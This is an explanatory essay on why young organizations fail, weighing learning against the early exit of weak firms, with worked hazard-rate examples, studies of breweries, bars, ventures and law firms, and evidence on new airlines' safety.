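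Communes may be a poor guide to businesses, since their members live together and a quarrel over leadership can end the commune. Fackler and colleagues found a slight increase in the risk of closure among old West German establishments, but they counted closures of every kind, so some of the increase may come from healthy firms whose owners retired without a successor. Mueller and Stegmaier (2015), in *Economic failure and the role of plant age and size*, counted only bankruptcies in Germany and found that the risk fell substantially with age. Plants no more than five years old accounted for 61% of the bankruptcies.

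### Which populations show which pattern

The liability of newness is clearest among ventures that researchers follow from the founder's first steps, when most founders have invested little and lose little by quitting. Death rates also fell with age among voluntary social service organizations, from 5.2% in the first year to 3.7% in the fifth and 2.7% in the tenth, according to a 1986 study that Yang and Aldrich cite. But that study used a Gompertz model, so it could not have detected a brief period of low risk just after founding.

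The liability of adolescence appears among businesses that have formally opened and have some savings to spend. The risk of failure peaked within a year for small businesses in Munich and after several years for German manufacturers. It could peak later still for organizations with larger endowments. This may be why fewer companies than expected disappeared in their first years on the North American stock market, just after raising money by selling shares to the public.

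The risk of failure is most likely to rise in old age where organizations stay small and keep doing the same thing while their members or customers change, but this rise is not inevitable. State bar associations, the professional bodies for American lawyers, had a cumulative hazard of about 1 by their twentieth year, which implies that about 37% survived that long. The cumulative hazard hardly increased after that, so almost none of the survivors failed. For semiconductor manufacturers it was about 2 by the same age, which implies that 14% survived, and it kept rising considerably. Lawyers' need for a professional body changes slowly, while a chip maker's products can be out of date within a few years.

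The honeymoon argument also affects how to judge a surviving young organization. A café that starts with a year's savings and survives for three years has probably found enough customers to cover its costs. We learn much less when a company with ten years' funding survives that long, because it could have done so with no customers and few working routines.

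## Does age protect organizations, or do the weak ones leave early?

The failure rate of a group of organizations can fall year after year even if none of them improves. Weak organizations tend to fail early, so strong ones make up a growing share of those that remain. This process, called selection, can produce the same decline that Stinchcombe attributed to learning, which he said happens as members work out their roles, come to trust each other and win customers.

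Selection is hard to rule out because records rarely show which organizations were weak to begin with. A register may list a restaurant's opening date and number of employees, but not how well the chef cooks. Researchers call these unrecorded differences in quality "unobserved heterogeneity".

### Mixing weak and strong firms

Suppose 1,000 firms open in the same year. Half are weak and have a 30% chance of failing each year, while the rest are strong and have a 5% chance. These chances never change.

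| Year | Weak firms open at start | Strong firms open at start | Weak share | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 350 | 475 | 42% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 245 | 451 | 35% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 120 | 407 | 23% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 315 | 6% | 6.5% |

The average hazard rate falls by almost two-thirds in ten years, nearly as much as it did in the American cohort of 1994. But a weak firm that is still open after nine years has the same hazard rate as on the day it opened.

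Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, worked out the general rule for populations of people, animals and machines. If w(t) is the share of weak members among those still alive at age t, the hazard rate an observer sees is

h(t) = w(t) × h(weak) + (1 − w(t)) × h(strong)

In the fifth year of the example, the observed rate is 0.23 × 30% + 0.77 × 5%, or about 10.7%. As w(t) shrinks, the observed rate approaches the rate of the strong group. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of released prisoners, who reoffend less often the longer they have been free. Each person may become less likely to reoffend over time, or some may have reformed while others never will and are soon back in prison.

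A mixture can also imitate the liability of adolescence. Divorce rates rise during the first years of marriage and then fall, and Vaupel and Yashin show that this curve would appear if some marriages were immune to divorce and the rest weakened steadily. Similarly, suppose half of a cohort of firms can never fail, while the other half have a hazard rate of 5% in the first year, rising by five percentage points each year. The average hazard rate among surviving firms rises from 2.5% in the first year to about 9% in the fifth, then falls to about 5% by the ninth, even though no individual firm's risk ever falls.

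We cannot distinguish these cases from real improvement using survival records. If 1,000 identical firms all became safer at the right pace, with the hazard rate falling from 17.5% in the first year to 6.5% in the tenth, we would expect the same number of closures each year as in the table.

### Reserves and luck

Firms don't even have to differ at the start. In 1991 Daniel Levinthal, one of the two researchers behind the honeymoon argument, published a model in which identical organizations drift apart by chance. Le Mens and colleagues later built on it. An organization has a stock of capital, which can include goodwill and equipment as well as money. In each period the stock changes according to

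K(t) = K(t−1) + μ + η(t)

Here K is capital, μ is average performance (what the organization gains or loses in a typical period), and η is luck, which averages zero. K follows what mathematicians call a random walk, and the organization fails when K reaches zero.

In a simple version, average performance is zero, and each year luck brings a gain of 1, a loss of 1 or no change, with equal probability. The table shows the hazard rates for three cohorts that differ only in their starting capital.

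| Year | Starting capital of 1 | Starting capital of 2 | Starting capital of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 5.2% | 3.7% |

A firm that starts with 1 can fail after a single bad year, so that cohort shows a liability of newness. A firm that starts with 2 needs at least two bad years to fail, so the risk peaks in the second year. If it starts with 3, the risk peaks in the fifth year. The last two cohorts show a liability of adolescence, although average performance is the same in every year and every firm in a cohort begins with the same chances.

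The hazard rate eventually falls because the survivors have been lucky. Of the firms that start with 2 units of capital, about 55% are still open after ten years. Gains and losses cancel out on average, so the mean capital of the whole cohort, counting failed firms as zero, is still 2. The survivors must then average about 3.6 units, and most of them are too far from zero to fail soon. Their age doesn't protect them, since a thirty-year-old firm with one unit left has the same one-in-three chance of failing within the year as a new firm with one unit.

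Levinthal also estimated the random walk on data from real organizations and compared it with a Makeham model of the same organizations, one of the standard curves that Glenn Carroll had used in 1983. According to Le Mens and colleagues, the Makeham model indicated a liability of newness, but the random walk indicated a liability of aging, in which an organization's risk of failure rises with age. If the random walk is right, the typical organization was slowly losing capital, and the population looked safer with age only because those with the least capital kept dropping out.

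This may also explain why studies that control for size so often find that risk rises with age. Le Mens and colleagues suggest that size is a rough measure of capital. Suppose every firm in an industry shrinks a little each year, and the smallest ones fail. The average survivor can still be larger than the average firm was at the start. In that case, a study that ignores size finds that older firms fail less, while one that compares firms of equal size comes closer to measuring each firm's decline.

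### Adding learning

Levinthal's original model had no place for learning, because average performance never changed. In 2011 Le Mens and colleagues let it change with age:

μ(t) = μ₀ + β × arctan(γt)

Performance at founding is μ₀. The arctangent climbs quickly at first and levels off at about 1.57, so performance approaches μ₀ + 1.57β, and γ determines how fast. As an organization learns in the way Stinchcombe described, it gains more, or loses less, in a typical period.

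The effect on an organization's own risk depends on whether its performance is above or below zero when it opens. Suppose a bakery and a bookshop both start with capital of 2, and the performance of each rises by 0.1 per period (a straight line is simpler than an arctangent). In the first period, the bakery's performance is +0.1 and the bookshop's is −0.3. Luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the model that Le Mens and colleagues estimated. The table shows each shop's capital after each period if its luck is average, and the chance that bad luck in that period alone would have wiped it out.

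| Period | Bakery: performance | Capital | Hazard rate | Bookshop: performance | Capital | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8% | −0.3 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| 2 | +0.2 | 2.3 | 1.1% | −0.2 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 3 | +0.3 | 2.6 | 0.5% | −0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1% |
| 4 | +0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.4 | 8.1% |
| 5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | under 0.1% | +0.1 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 6 | +0.6 | 4.1 | under 0.1% | +0.2 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
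| 7 | +0.7 | 4.8 | under 0.1% | +0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

The bakery makes money from the beginning, so its hazard rate falls from the start. The bookshop learns just as fast but loses money at first, so its hazard rate rises until its performance reaches zero and then declines. If a print shop started at −0.3 and never improved, its hazard rate would rise from 4.5% in the first period to 8.1%, 13.6% and 21.2% in the next three. The model can produce a liability of newness, of adolescence or of aging, depending on how an organization starts and how much it learns.

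These risks are for single shops with average luck, and the failure rate of a cohort can follow a different pattern. If a thousand copies of the bakery opened together, about 1.8% would fail in the first period and about 4.3% of the survivors would fail in the second, because some survivors would already have had one bad period. The cohort would show a brief liability of adolescence even though the bakery with average luck was getting safer throughout.

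Le Mens and colleagues suggest ways to test the theory on founding conditions. Restaurants compete locally, so those that open on a street with few rivals should more often start above zero and show a liability of newness, while those that open among many rivals should more often show a liability of adolescence. Companies that spend heavily on experiments should also more often show a liability of adolescence. They are more likely to begin below zero because their costs are high from the start, while any benefit to customers comes later.

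### Microbreweries and brewpubs

Le Mens and colleagues estimated the model with data on 553 American microbreweries and 929 brewpubs, which are bars or restaurants that brew their own beer. The brewpubs operated mostly between 1980 and 1997. Both kinds started with plenty of capital, about 5.7 or 5.8 times the standard deviation of a single period's luck. Their performance started very low, at −3.0 on the same scale, and then improved. Brewpubs began to gain capital after 4.6 years. The estimates imply that both kinds have a liability of adolescence that, like the bookshop's, comes from learning at a loss.

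In their later paper they allowed the benefits of learning to wear off by replacing β with β + Ωt. A negative Ω means that performance eventually declines, as it would if beer drinkers' tastes changed. For microbreweries the estimate of Ω was −0.02 with a standard error of 6.77, which is too imprecise to show whether Ω is negative. For brewpubs it was clearly negative. By the new estimates, brewpubs gain capital from the age of 3.9 years and lose it again from 12.6 years.

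The evidence for the later decline is weaker than it looks. Allowing for it raised the log-likelihood, a measure of model fit, only modestly, from −672.3 to −669.6. Le Mens and colleagues also report a better score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter, but that score appears to omit the penalty for Ω. With the penalty included, the simpler model does slightly better, at about 1,379 against 1,380 (lower is better). In addition, few brewpubs can have been observed long past the age of 12.6, because one that opened in 1980 would have been only 17 in 1997.

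The estimates of learning also deserve some caution. They rely on capital and performance inferred from how long breweries lasted, not measured directly, so they depend on the assumption that performance follows an arctangent. The model included a term for unobserved heterogeneity, but the data could hardly determine its value. For brewpubs, the estimate was 11.9 with a standard error of 39.9. The brewery results show that learning can explain the pattern, but not how much of it selection could explain instead.

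### Evidence that can separate learning from selection

The most common approach is to add unobserved heterogeneity to a statistical model and see whether an effect of age remains. Singh and Lumsden report that Michael Hannan did this in 1988 and still found that the hazard rate fell with age. Takizawa and a co-author studied Japanese firms between 1995 and 2002 and found that hidden differences had a statistically significant effect on survival, but not a large one. Their main interest was productivity, though, and their result tells us more about whether unproductive firms fail than about whether old ones survive. (Firms that later closed were already doing worse five years earlier, which is what one would expect if organizations use up their capital gradually.)

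Models of this kind require an assumption about how hidden quality varies between firms, because nobody has measured it. Changing that assumption can make an apparent effect of age look like an effect of selection, or the reverse. Better tests use information from outside the survival records.

Founders' earlier experience is one indication of how good a firm was when it started. Thompson (2005), in *Selection and Firm Survival*, followed American iron and steel shipyards from 1825 to 1914. Larger and older yards survived better, as usual. But when Thompson used experience before entry as a stand-in for quality, the effects of both age and size disappeared, which suggests that the yards that lasted were better from the beginning.

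This is the strongest evidence for selection among these studies, because the effect of age disappears once measured experience is taken into account. The result is still partly consistent with Stinchcombe, since experienced founders bring some of the skills and ties that new organizations usually lack. But it contradicts the idea that other firms acquire them with time. If inexperienced yards had caught up by learning, their disadvantage should have shrunk as they aged. Selection should also have shrunk it, because the worst inexperienced yards would have closed first. Thompson found instead that the benefit of experience was large and extremely persistent, which the standard explanations of why experience helps do not predict.

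Researchers can also follow the performance of the same firms over time. Abbring and Campbell (2003), in *A Firm's First Year*, used monthly alcohol tax returns to track 305 new bars in Texas, all owned by single-location firms. After a year, 20% of the bars had closed, and the average sales of the remaining ones had grown considerably. An average can rise this way even if no bar improves. If one bar sells $10,000 of drinks a month and another sells $30,000, their average is $20,000. If the smaller bar closes, the average rises to $30,000, even though the remaining bar sells no more than before. Abbring and Campbell compared the first sales of all the bars with those of the survivors, and used the difference in a model of when owners decide to close. They concluded that selection accounted for all the growth in the survivors' average sales.

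The Texas bars also provide a new explanation for the liability of adolescence. Few closed in the first months, and closures then became more frequent until the twelfth month. This timing fitted a yearly cycle of fixed costs better than the honeymoon argument, which suggests that owners need time to find out whether a bar is profitable. Abbring and Campbell found no evidence of such learning. The yearly cycle probably arises because many owners sign annual leases. An owner who has committed to twelve months' rent saves little by closing in the fifth month, but can save a lot by not renewing. However, a year is a short time in which to look for learning, and a bar is a simple business, so the result might not carry over to a company whose product takes several years to develop.

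An earlier test examined whether a firm's first sales keep predicting its later ones. If a firm's quality is fixed from the start, its early sales should stay informative throughout its life. If it can change its quality by investing, its early sales should matter less over time. According to Abbring and Campbell, a 1998 study by Pakes and Ericson found the first pattern among retailers in Wisconsin and the second among manufacturers. That would mean manufacturers can outgrow a bad start more easily than shops can. But Abbring and Campbell point out that the test is flawed because early sales can also predict later ones when firms differ only in size. A bar built for 200 customers will outsell one built for 40 every year, even if both are equally well run.

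Both processes can happen at once. *Selection Versus Evolutionary Adaptation* (1995), published by Statistics Canada, examined firms that entered an industry by building a new plant. The survivors improved relative to established firms, but the growth of the group as a whole came more from inefficient entrants leaving.

These studies suggest that selection explains much of the fall in failure rates, and perhaps all of it in some industries. Learning has been harder to find when researchers look for it directly, but they have looked in few places, and sales and survival are indirect measures of whether people have learned to work together. A company can have much better routines in its third year than in its first and still lose customers to a competitor whose routines improved faster.

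### Protecting firms until they mature

Governments sometimes help young firms with grants, tax relief or lighter rules, hoping that they will mature if they survive the first years. Whether this works depends on whether firms improve with age or the weak ones simply leave early. Suppose a grant adds 1 to the starting capital of the bookshop and the print shop from the earlier example. The bookshop's peak hazard rate drops from 8.1% to 0.8%, and it then becomes profitable and no longer needs help. The print shop will always lose 0.3 every period, so the grant delays its decline by a little over three periods. The two shops have the same capital and losses when they apply, so the government can't use those figures to tell which one will become profitable.

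The results of such a program are easy to misread. If a program halved the weak firms' hazard rate to 15% for three years and then ended, 736 of the 1,000 firms, half of them weak and half strong at the start, would be open at the start of the fourth year, instead of 600. The average hazard rate in that year would be 15.4%, compared with 12.1% without the program. The rate would be higher because the program had kept more weak firms alive, and they would now be failing at their usual rate. No firm would be worse off than it would have been without the program, so the higher rate would not show that the help had made firms dependent. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same illusion in medicine, where saving frail children can make it look as if doctors are getting worse at keeping old people alive.

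Random assignment does not solve this problem. Suppose a government assigns firms by lottery to a permanent advice service that cuts weak firms' hazard rate from 30% to 20% and does nothing for strong ones. In the first year, the firms with advice have an average hazard rate of 12.5%, five points lower than the others. By the sixth year the difference is gone, and after that the firms with advice fail slightly more often. The advice still helps each weak firm as much as before, but many more weak firms remain in the group that receives it. An evaluation should therefore compare how many firms from each original group are still open, not just the failure rates of the survivors.

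If failure rates fall with age mainly because weak firms leave early, letting those firms close is valuable in itself. Abbring and Campbell estimated that the option to close accounted for 124% of the value of a new bar in Texas. Without that option, the bar would have had a negative value, because its owner would have had to keep paying its fixed costs however badly it did. Policies that make closing slow or expensive could therefore discourage people from opening bars.

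Selection also improves a group only in qualities that help its members survive. Suppose half of the new trucking companies in a region skip brake inspections and save as much money as their extra accidents cost them. Careful and careless companies then close at the same rate, and ten years later half of the survivors still skip inspections. The industry's failure rate may have fallen sharply by then, because companies with bad routes or too much debt have closed. Its trucks would become safer only if careless companies learned better habits, or if somebody made carelessness expensive enough to put them out of business.

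## Which matters most: roles, routines or outside ties?

The surviving organizations had something that the failed ones lacked, whether they learned it or had it from the start. Stinchcombe's reasons suggest that it was settled roles, working routines, trust between members or ties with outsiders. Outside ties have the most consistent support across different kinds of organization. Routines probably help too, but researchers have measured them only roughly and have barely measured roles and trust.

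### Charities and outside recognition

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, compared two explanations for why young organizations fail, lack of outside acceptance and poor internal coordination. They studied voluntary social service organizations and recorded three signs of outside acceptance: a listing in a community directory, a charitable registration number, and the size of the board at founding. They also looked at internal changes, such as the arrival of a new chief executive. If young organizations close because of poor coordination, changes that force people to relearn their jobs should raise the death rate.

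All three signs of acceptance were associated with significantly lower death rates, while most internal changes made no difference. The exception was a change of chief executive, which was also associated with a lower death rate. Singh and colleagues suggest that replacing the chief executive may help an organization adapt. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearned roles are the main danger, because a new chief executive has the biggest role to learn.

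The result may not carry over to businesses. Someone who buys bread can judge the bakery, but a donor to a shelter for homeless teenagers rarely sees its work and has to rely on others to vouch for it. The three signs also bring benefits besides recognition. A registration number usually lets donors claim tax relief, and a larger board can raise more money. Getting registered also takes some competence, so part of the apparent benefit of legitimacy may come from good management.

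The test of coordination was also weaker than the test of legitimacy. A directory listing is direct evidence that someone outside has recognized the organization, while an internal change shows only that members had something to relearn, not how well they worked together before.

The type of change also matters. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) cites another 1986 paper by the same three researchers for the claim that an organization becomes more likely to fail, at least for a while, when it changes its central routines. Singh and Lumsden class a charity's sponsor as a core feature, and its structure and chief executive as peripheral ones. So a charity may cope easily with a new chief executive but be in danger if it loses the church that sponsors it.

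Outside conditions can affect survival without affecting how well an organization does its work. Singh and Lumsden describe a 1986 study of local newspapers in which political turmoil influenced how many papers opened and failed, but not their circulation. Customers, competitors, suppliers and regulators had more effect on circulation than on openings and failures.

### American ventures from their first steps

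Yang and Aldrich could test more of Stinchcombe's reasons because they used survey data on what founders had done and in which month. In 2005, interviewers screened 31,845 American adults to find people starting a business, then interviewed those founders again every year until 2011. The analysis covers 1,030 ventures, more than half of them with a single owner. A venture counted as ended when its founder had stopped working on it and nobody else was continuing it.

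About half of the ventures ended within the six years. The hazard rate was 3.1% a month at the first startup activity and fell steadily to about 1.5% by the 40th month. The paper also gives 2.6% as the highest rate, which contradicts the 3.1%, but both are well above the peak of 1.8% in Munich. If the rate fell in a straight line, about 60% of ventures would have ended by month 40 with a starting rate of 3.1%, or about 56% with a starting rate of 2.6%. The share that ended during the study is lower, partly because the survey could not include ventures that had ended before the first interview.

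Only two starting conditions clearly lowered the risk. One was experience in the same industry: five years of it cut the hazard rate by about 10%, and ten years by about 20%. The other was money invested in the first twelve months. The median was only about $700, and the returns diminished quickly. By the model's estimate, $1,000 cut the hazard rate by about 22% compared with almost nothing, and $5,000 cut it by about 26%. (The paper's text gives 36% for $5,000, which does not match its own coefficient.)

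Neither management experience nor having started other businesses helped. Yang and Aldrich suggest that managers in established organizations fill roles that other people defined, while founders have to create their own. This fits Stinchcombe's view that general skills are a poor substitute for knowing a particular job.

Help from friends and relatives made no clear difference either, perhaps because there was little of it. About 65% of the ventures had no outside helpers, and most helpers at the rest gave mainly advice and information.

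Yang and Aldrich expected ventures to do better if the owners had worked together before, but the data did not support this. However, only 8% of the ventures had such owners, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a one-fifth reduction in the hazard rate. The study therefore provides little evidence about trust.

The steps that founders took later had larger effects. The table gives the reduction in the hazard rate for each step, calculated from the paper's coefficients. The first column of figures comes from models that include only steps of the same kind, and the second comes from a model that includes all the steps.

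| Step | Kind of step | Reduction, same kind only | Reduction, all steps included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed an agreement on ownership | Routine | 46% | 44% |
| Retained an accountant | Routine | 32% | 28% |
| Retained a lawyer | Routine | 29% | 25% |
| Started preparing a business plan | Routine | 26% | 23% |
| Joined a trade association | Outside tie | 38% | 31% |
| Registered with a government agency | Outside tie | 27% | No clear effect |
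| Listed by Dun & Bradstreet | Outside tie | No clear effect | No clear effect |

For example, a venture with a hazard rate of 2% a month has a 62% chance of lasting two years. If joining a trade association cuts the rate by 30%, to 1.4% a month, the chance rises to 71%.

Money invested after the first year also helped. An additional $1,000 was associated with a 25% lower hazard rate, and an additional $5,000 with a 30% lower rate. Once the model included this later money, the initial investment no longer had a significant effect. But founders who invested a lot early usually invested a lot later too, so this doesn't mean early money is useless.

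In the table, all four routine steps keep a clear effect in the model that includes every step, but only one of the three outside ties does. This suggests that routines matter more, though the study measures them only loosely. By routines, Stinchcombe meant patterns that people learn by working together. A founder can retain an accountant in an afternoon, or start a business plan and never return to it, so taking these steps doesn't show that anyone has learned such a pattern.

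### Did the steps help, or were these ventures already doing well?

Founders whose ventures look promising have more reason to hire a lawyer. Suppose 100 people are each starting a business. Half of the businesses are promising and have a 10% chance of failing in the next year, while the other half have a 40% chance. Hiring a lawyer doesn't change these chances, but 60% of the founders with promising businesses hire one, compared with 20% of the rest. Of the 40 businesses with a lawyer, 30 are promising, and 7 of the 40 (17.5%) should fail. Of the 60 without one, 18 (30%) should fail. The failure rate would be 42% lower for businesses with a lawyer, a bigger gap than the one in the table, even though the lawyers had no effect.

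Yang and Aldrich tried to rule this out by controlling for financial performance over time. Revenue alone made no difference to survival, but ventures that earned more than they spent had a 65% lower hazard rate. The routine steps, the trade association and the later money still had significant effects, so they were not simply signs that a business was already making money.

The control works only once good prospects show up in the accounts. A founder with no sales may have a letter from a hospital that wants to order 200 units, and may hire a lawyer to write the contract. In the data, this venture differs from one with no sales and no interested customers only in having a lawyer. If it survives because of the hospital's order, the lawyer will appear to be the reason.

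This objection applies to some of the steps more than others. Ventures with positive cash flow were considerably more likely to have an accountant (a correlation of 0.37), and a business with no income has few accounts to keep. Business plans had almost no correlation with cash flow (0.08), so their benefit is harder to explain as a by-product of success, though a plan may still be a sign of a careful founder. The ownership agreement had the largest effect, but a sole owner has nobody to sign one with, and the founders who did sign one probably already expected to have profits to divide.

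Commitment could explain part of the pattern too. Ventures with at least one owner working on them full time had a 25% lower hazard rate. Yang and Aldrich argue that this works through the organizing steps, because the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included them. But the effect only shrank to 20%, and it barely missed the usual threshold for significance, so most of the benefit seems to come from something other than these steps.

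The objection also weakens the paper's broader conclusion, that survival depends more on what founders do after starting than on what they bring. A venture's success can lead its founder to invest another $5,000, but it cannot change how many years the founder had already spent in the industry. The comparison is therefore biased toward the later steps. A better test would be to offer free legal and accounting help to a random half of a group of new ventures and count how many from each half were still open several years later.

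### Routines from a former employer

Founders who leave an employer to start a firm in the same industry, as the founders of several AI companies did, already know one complete way of doing the work, so they do not have to invent every routine. Researchers call the old employer the parent firm and the new firm its offspring. In *Organizational Genealogy*, Howard calls the advantages that pass between them legacy benefits.

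Phillips looked for such benefits among 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996, using an annual directory of each firm's lawyers to trace where founders had worked. In 137 of the firms, at least one founder had worked for another Silicon Valley law firm in the previous three years. The founders of most other firms had no recent local experience, although many had probably practiced elsewhere.

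In their first six years, the offspring had a hazard rate about 38% lower than that of comparable firms without a local parent, but after that there was no clear difference. The founders of offspring were slightly younger on average than other founders, and most of their teams were no larger, so neither general experience nor size explains the advantage. As in the American ventures, the advantage came from experience in the particular business.

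We would expect this timing if the other firms caught up, either because they learned or because the weakest of them closed. In Thompson's shipyards, by contrast, the benefit of experience lasted, perhaps because a shipyard has more to learn than a law firm.

The founder's former rank also mattered. Firms whose founders had been name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm carries, had the lowest hazard rate. It was about 56% lower than for firms whose founders had been associates, who are salaried junior lawyers. A name partner knows how to run a firm, but also knows its most important clients and may take some along. The directory did not record clients, so Phillips could not fully separate the effect of founders' routines from that of the business they brought.

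Routines more easily explain some of the other results. Nineteen of the offspring had more than one parent firm. Their founders probably had more contacts between them, but also disagreed more about how to run a practice. These offspring had more than twice the hazard rate of those with one parent, although the estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them. Name partners also did worse if they came from large firms, while lower-ranked founders did better. Phillips suggests that senior lawyers brought the complicated routines of a large firm to a small one that did not need them. Later research on Silicon Valley law firms linked the gender hierarchy of the parent firm to women's chances of advancement in its offspring, so founders evidently also carry over habits that have little to do with clients.

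Founders can bring bad routines as well as good ones. Offspring whose parent had failed in the three years before their founding failed at more than twice the rate of other offspring. They may have inherited poor working habits, or there may have been few clients left to take. The founders' departure could also have damaged both firms, but then the effect should have been strongest while the offspring were young, and Phillips found no sign of that.

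The parent firm's hazard rate rose too, by a factor of about four, when a member left to start a new firm, and by the model's estimates it took around 14 years to return to normal. The rate was about 1.5 times normal when the offspring worked in no more than a quarter of the parent's practice areas, and five to seven times normal when the overlap was greater. This suggests that the parent was hurt mainly by losing clients to a new rival. Phillips concedes that the harm from disrupted routines was less clear.

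To test whether lawyers leave because their firm is already failing, Phillips checked whether firms with a high predicted risk of failure produced more offspring, and found no significant relation. No firm in the study had more than 500 lawyers, and losing one senior employee would probably harm a large company much less.

The branch offices in the study provide the best comparison of routines with outside ties. A San Francisco law firm that opens a Silicon Valley branch can give it established procedures, but the branch is new to the local market. Branches of San Francisco firms had a hazard rate about 50% higher than independent firms without a local parent. If routines were what new firms mainly lacked, the branches' rate should have been lower. Part of the difference may arise because a head office can easily close a branch and move its lawyers elsewhere, while partners who close their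 own firm lose their livelihood. Even so, mature routines did not make up for whatever the branches lacked.

### What a new organization can buy, hire or copy

A new organization can get some of what it lacks within weeks by raising money, paying an accountant to set up its books and joining a trade association. These steps probably help less than they appear to in the table, because promising ventures are more likely to take them.

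Industry knowledge takes years to acquire, but an organization can get it quickly by hiring people who already have it. Hiring also brings in some outside ties, as when a lawyer's clients or a salesperson's customers follow them to a new employer. The evidence from law firms suggests that people are easier to combine if they learned the work in the same place. Founders from three different firms may each bring an excellent procedure for handling complaints, but they still have to agree on which one to use.

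Copying takes little effort, but the copy has to suit the new organization. A firm of four lawyers that adopts the approval process of a firm of 300 may spend more time on approvals than on clients. The mistake can be hard to correct later. Singh and Lumsden describe Stinchcombe's argument that organizations take on features of their surroundings when they are founded and then resist changing them.

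Roles take longer to learn, even with experienced staff. Phillips (2001), in *The Promotion Paradox*, found that young law firms in Silicon Valley were more likely than old ones to fail and to promote associates to partner. Partners manage the firm and deal with its clients, which a good associate may not do well, so a young firm is likely to have more people who are new to its most important job. This does not show that unlearned roles cause failure. Phillips argues that weak firms have to offer better chances of promotion to attract staff, in which case the risk of failure leads to the promotions.

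Trust and reputation also depend on shared history. A supplier, for example, learns whether a customer pays on time only after several bills. A founder can build both faster by hiring former colleagues or relying on the reputation of a well-known backer, but there is little evidence on how much shared history this replaces.

A founder has little control over whether people accept a new kind of organization. In 1986 Michael Hannan argued that such organizations gain legitimacy as they become more numerous, which lowers their death rate until competition among them raises it again. Singh and Lumsden consider the evidence for this strong, although studies of early telephone companies found only the effect of competition. Banks, customers and officials may not understand the first few organizations of a new kind until more are founded.

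Organizations also don't develop routines automatically as they age. Glenn Carroll and Hannan suggested that organizations founded amid intense competition cannot spare the resources to formalize their structures and routines, and so remain weaker competitors at every age. Such a firm could be ten years old and still lack routines that a firm founded under less competition had in its third year.

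## Do new organizations have more accidents?

In most comparisons, new airlines and trucking companies have had more accidents than established ones, but the difference is often small or depends on a handful of crashes. The evidence is stronger that new companies have more warning signs, such as engine trouble in flight and broken safety rules. In workplaces generally, researchers have found that a firm's age has little or no effect on injuries.

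### Closing and causing harm

So far, "failure" has meant closure. An organization can also fail by hurting people, and often only one of the two happens. A new bookshop that goes bankrupt after a year has probably injured nobody. ValuJet, an American airline, started flying in October 1993. One of its planes crashed near Miami in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, yet the airline was carrying passengers again by the end of September.

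Safety can even make closure more likely. Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, examined 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with safe workplaces were significantly less likely to survive, because safety costs money. A roofing company that gives its workers harnesses and the time to attach them has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor may go years without a fall.

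Workers' compensation records for about 54,000 new small businesses in British Columbia show the opposite pattern. Businesses that closed in their second year averaged 9.7 injuries per 100 workers a year, while those that lasted more than five years had averaged 3.9 in their first year. Both results could be correct. Poor management can cause both injuries and financial losses, but if two companies are equally well run, the one with lower costs may be more likely to survive. Closure rates therefore don't reliably show how safe young organizations are.

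### New airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States began to remove federal control over airline routes and fares, and many new airlines entered the market. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, compared the new jet airlines with the established ones between 1979 and 1986. They measured the death risk per flight, which is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate it, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash and divided the total by the number of flights. On average, the new airlines had twelve times the risk of the established ones.

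*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, gives the risks as one in 870,000 flights for 19 new airlines and one in 11.8 million for the established ones, which implies a ratio of nearly 14. Only three of the new airlines had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. In 1982, Air Florida's crash killed 70 of 74 passengers and World Airways' killed 2 of 196. Midwest Express's crash killed all 31 in 1985.

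The three fractions add up to about 1.96, so at a risk of one in 870,000 the new airlines must have made about 1.7 million flights. At the established airlines' risk, the fractions for that many flights would have totaled only 0.14. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which Barnett and Higgins found statistically significant. But three crashes are too few to show how large it is. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The new airlines' true risk could have been anywhere from two or three times to more than thirty times that of the established airlines.

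The other 16 new airlines had no fatal crashes, but that is weak evidence that they were safer than the three that did. The 19 airlines averaged about 90,000 flights and 0.16 fatal crashes each. If all of them had been equally dangerous, each would have had about an 85% chance of avoiding a fatal crash, so we would expect about 16 of them to have none. An airline with few flights can go years without a fatal crash even if it is unsafe.

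A more serious problem is that some of these airlines were not new organizations. Air Florida had flown within Florida before 1978 and then expanded very quickly, and World Airways had flown charters for decades before it added scheduled flights. Their crashes account for about half of the new airlines' measured risk. Of the three, only Midwest Express started after deregulation. So the result partly reflects older companies that grew quickly or took on unfamiliar work.

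*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) describes a study by Kanafani and Keeler that compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. They looked at maintenance spending, inspection results, near midair collisions and accidents, and could not show that the new airlines were less safe. They found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. However, they counted Braniff and Continental as new, although both were old airlines that had come back from bankruptcy.

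Savage made a similar comparison for 1991 to 1995, by which time Midwest Express was in the established group. New jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and lesser incidents per 100,000 departures, about 50% more than the 5.1 of established jet airlines. They also had more near collisions, although their pilots broke fewer flight rules or instructions. Savage estimated that the higher accident rate caused 1.3 additional deaths a year. The number is small because the new airlines made only about 145,000 flights a year, compared with 5.8 million by the established jet airlines.

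### Accidents and incidents by year of operation

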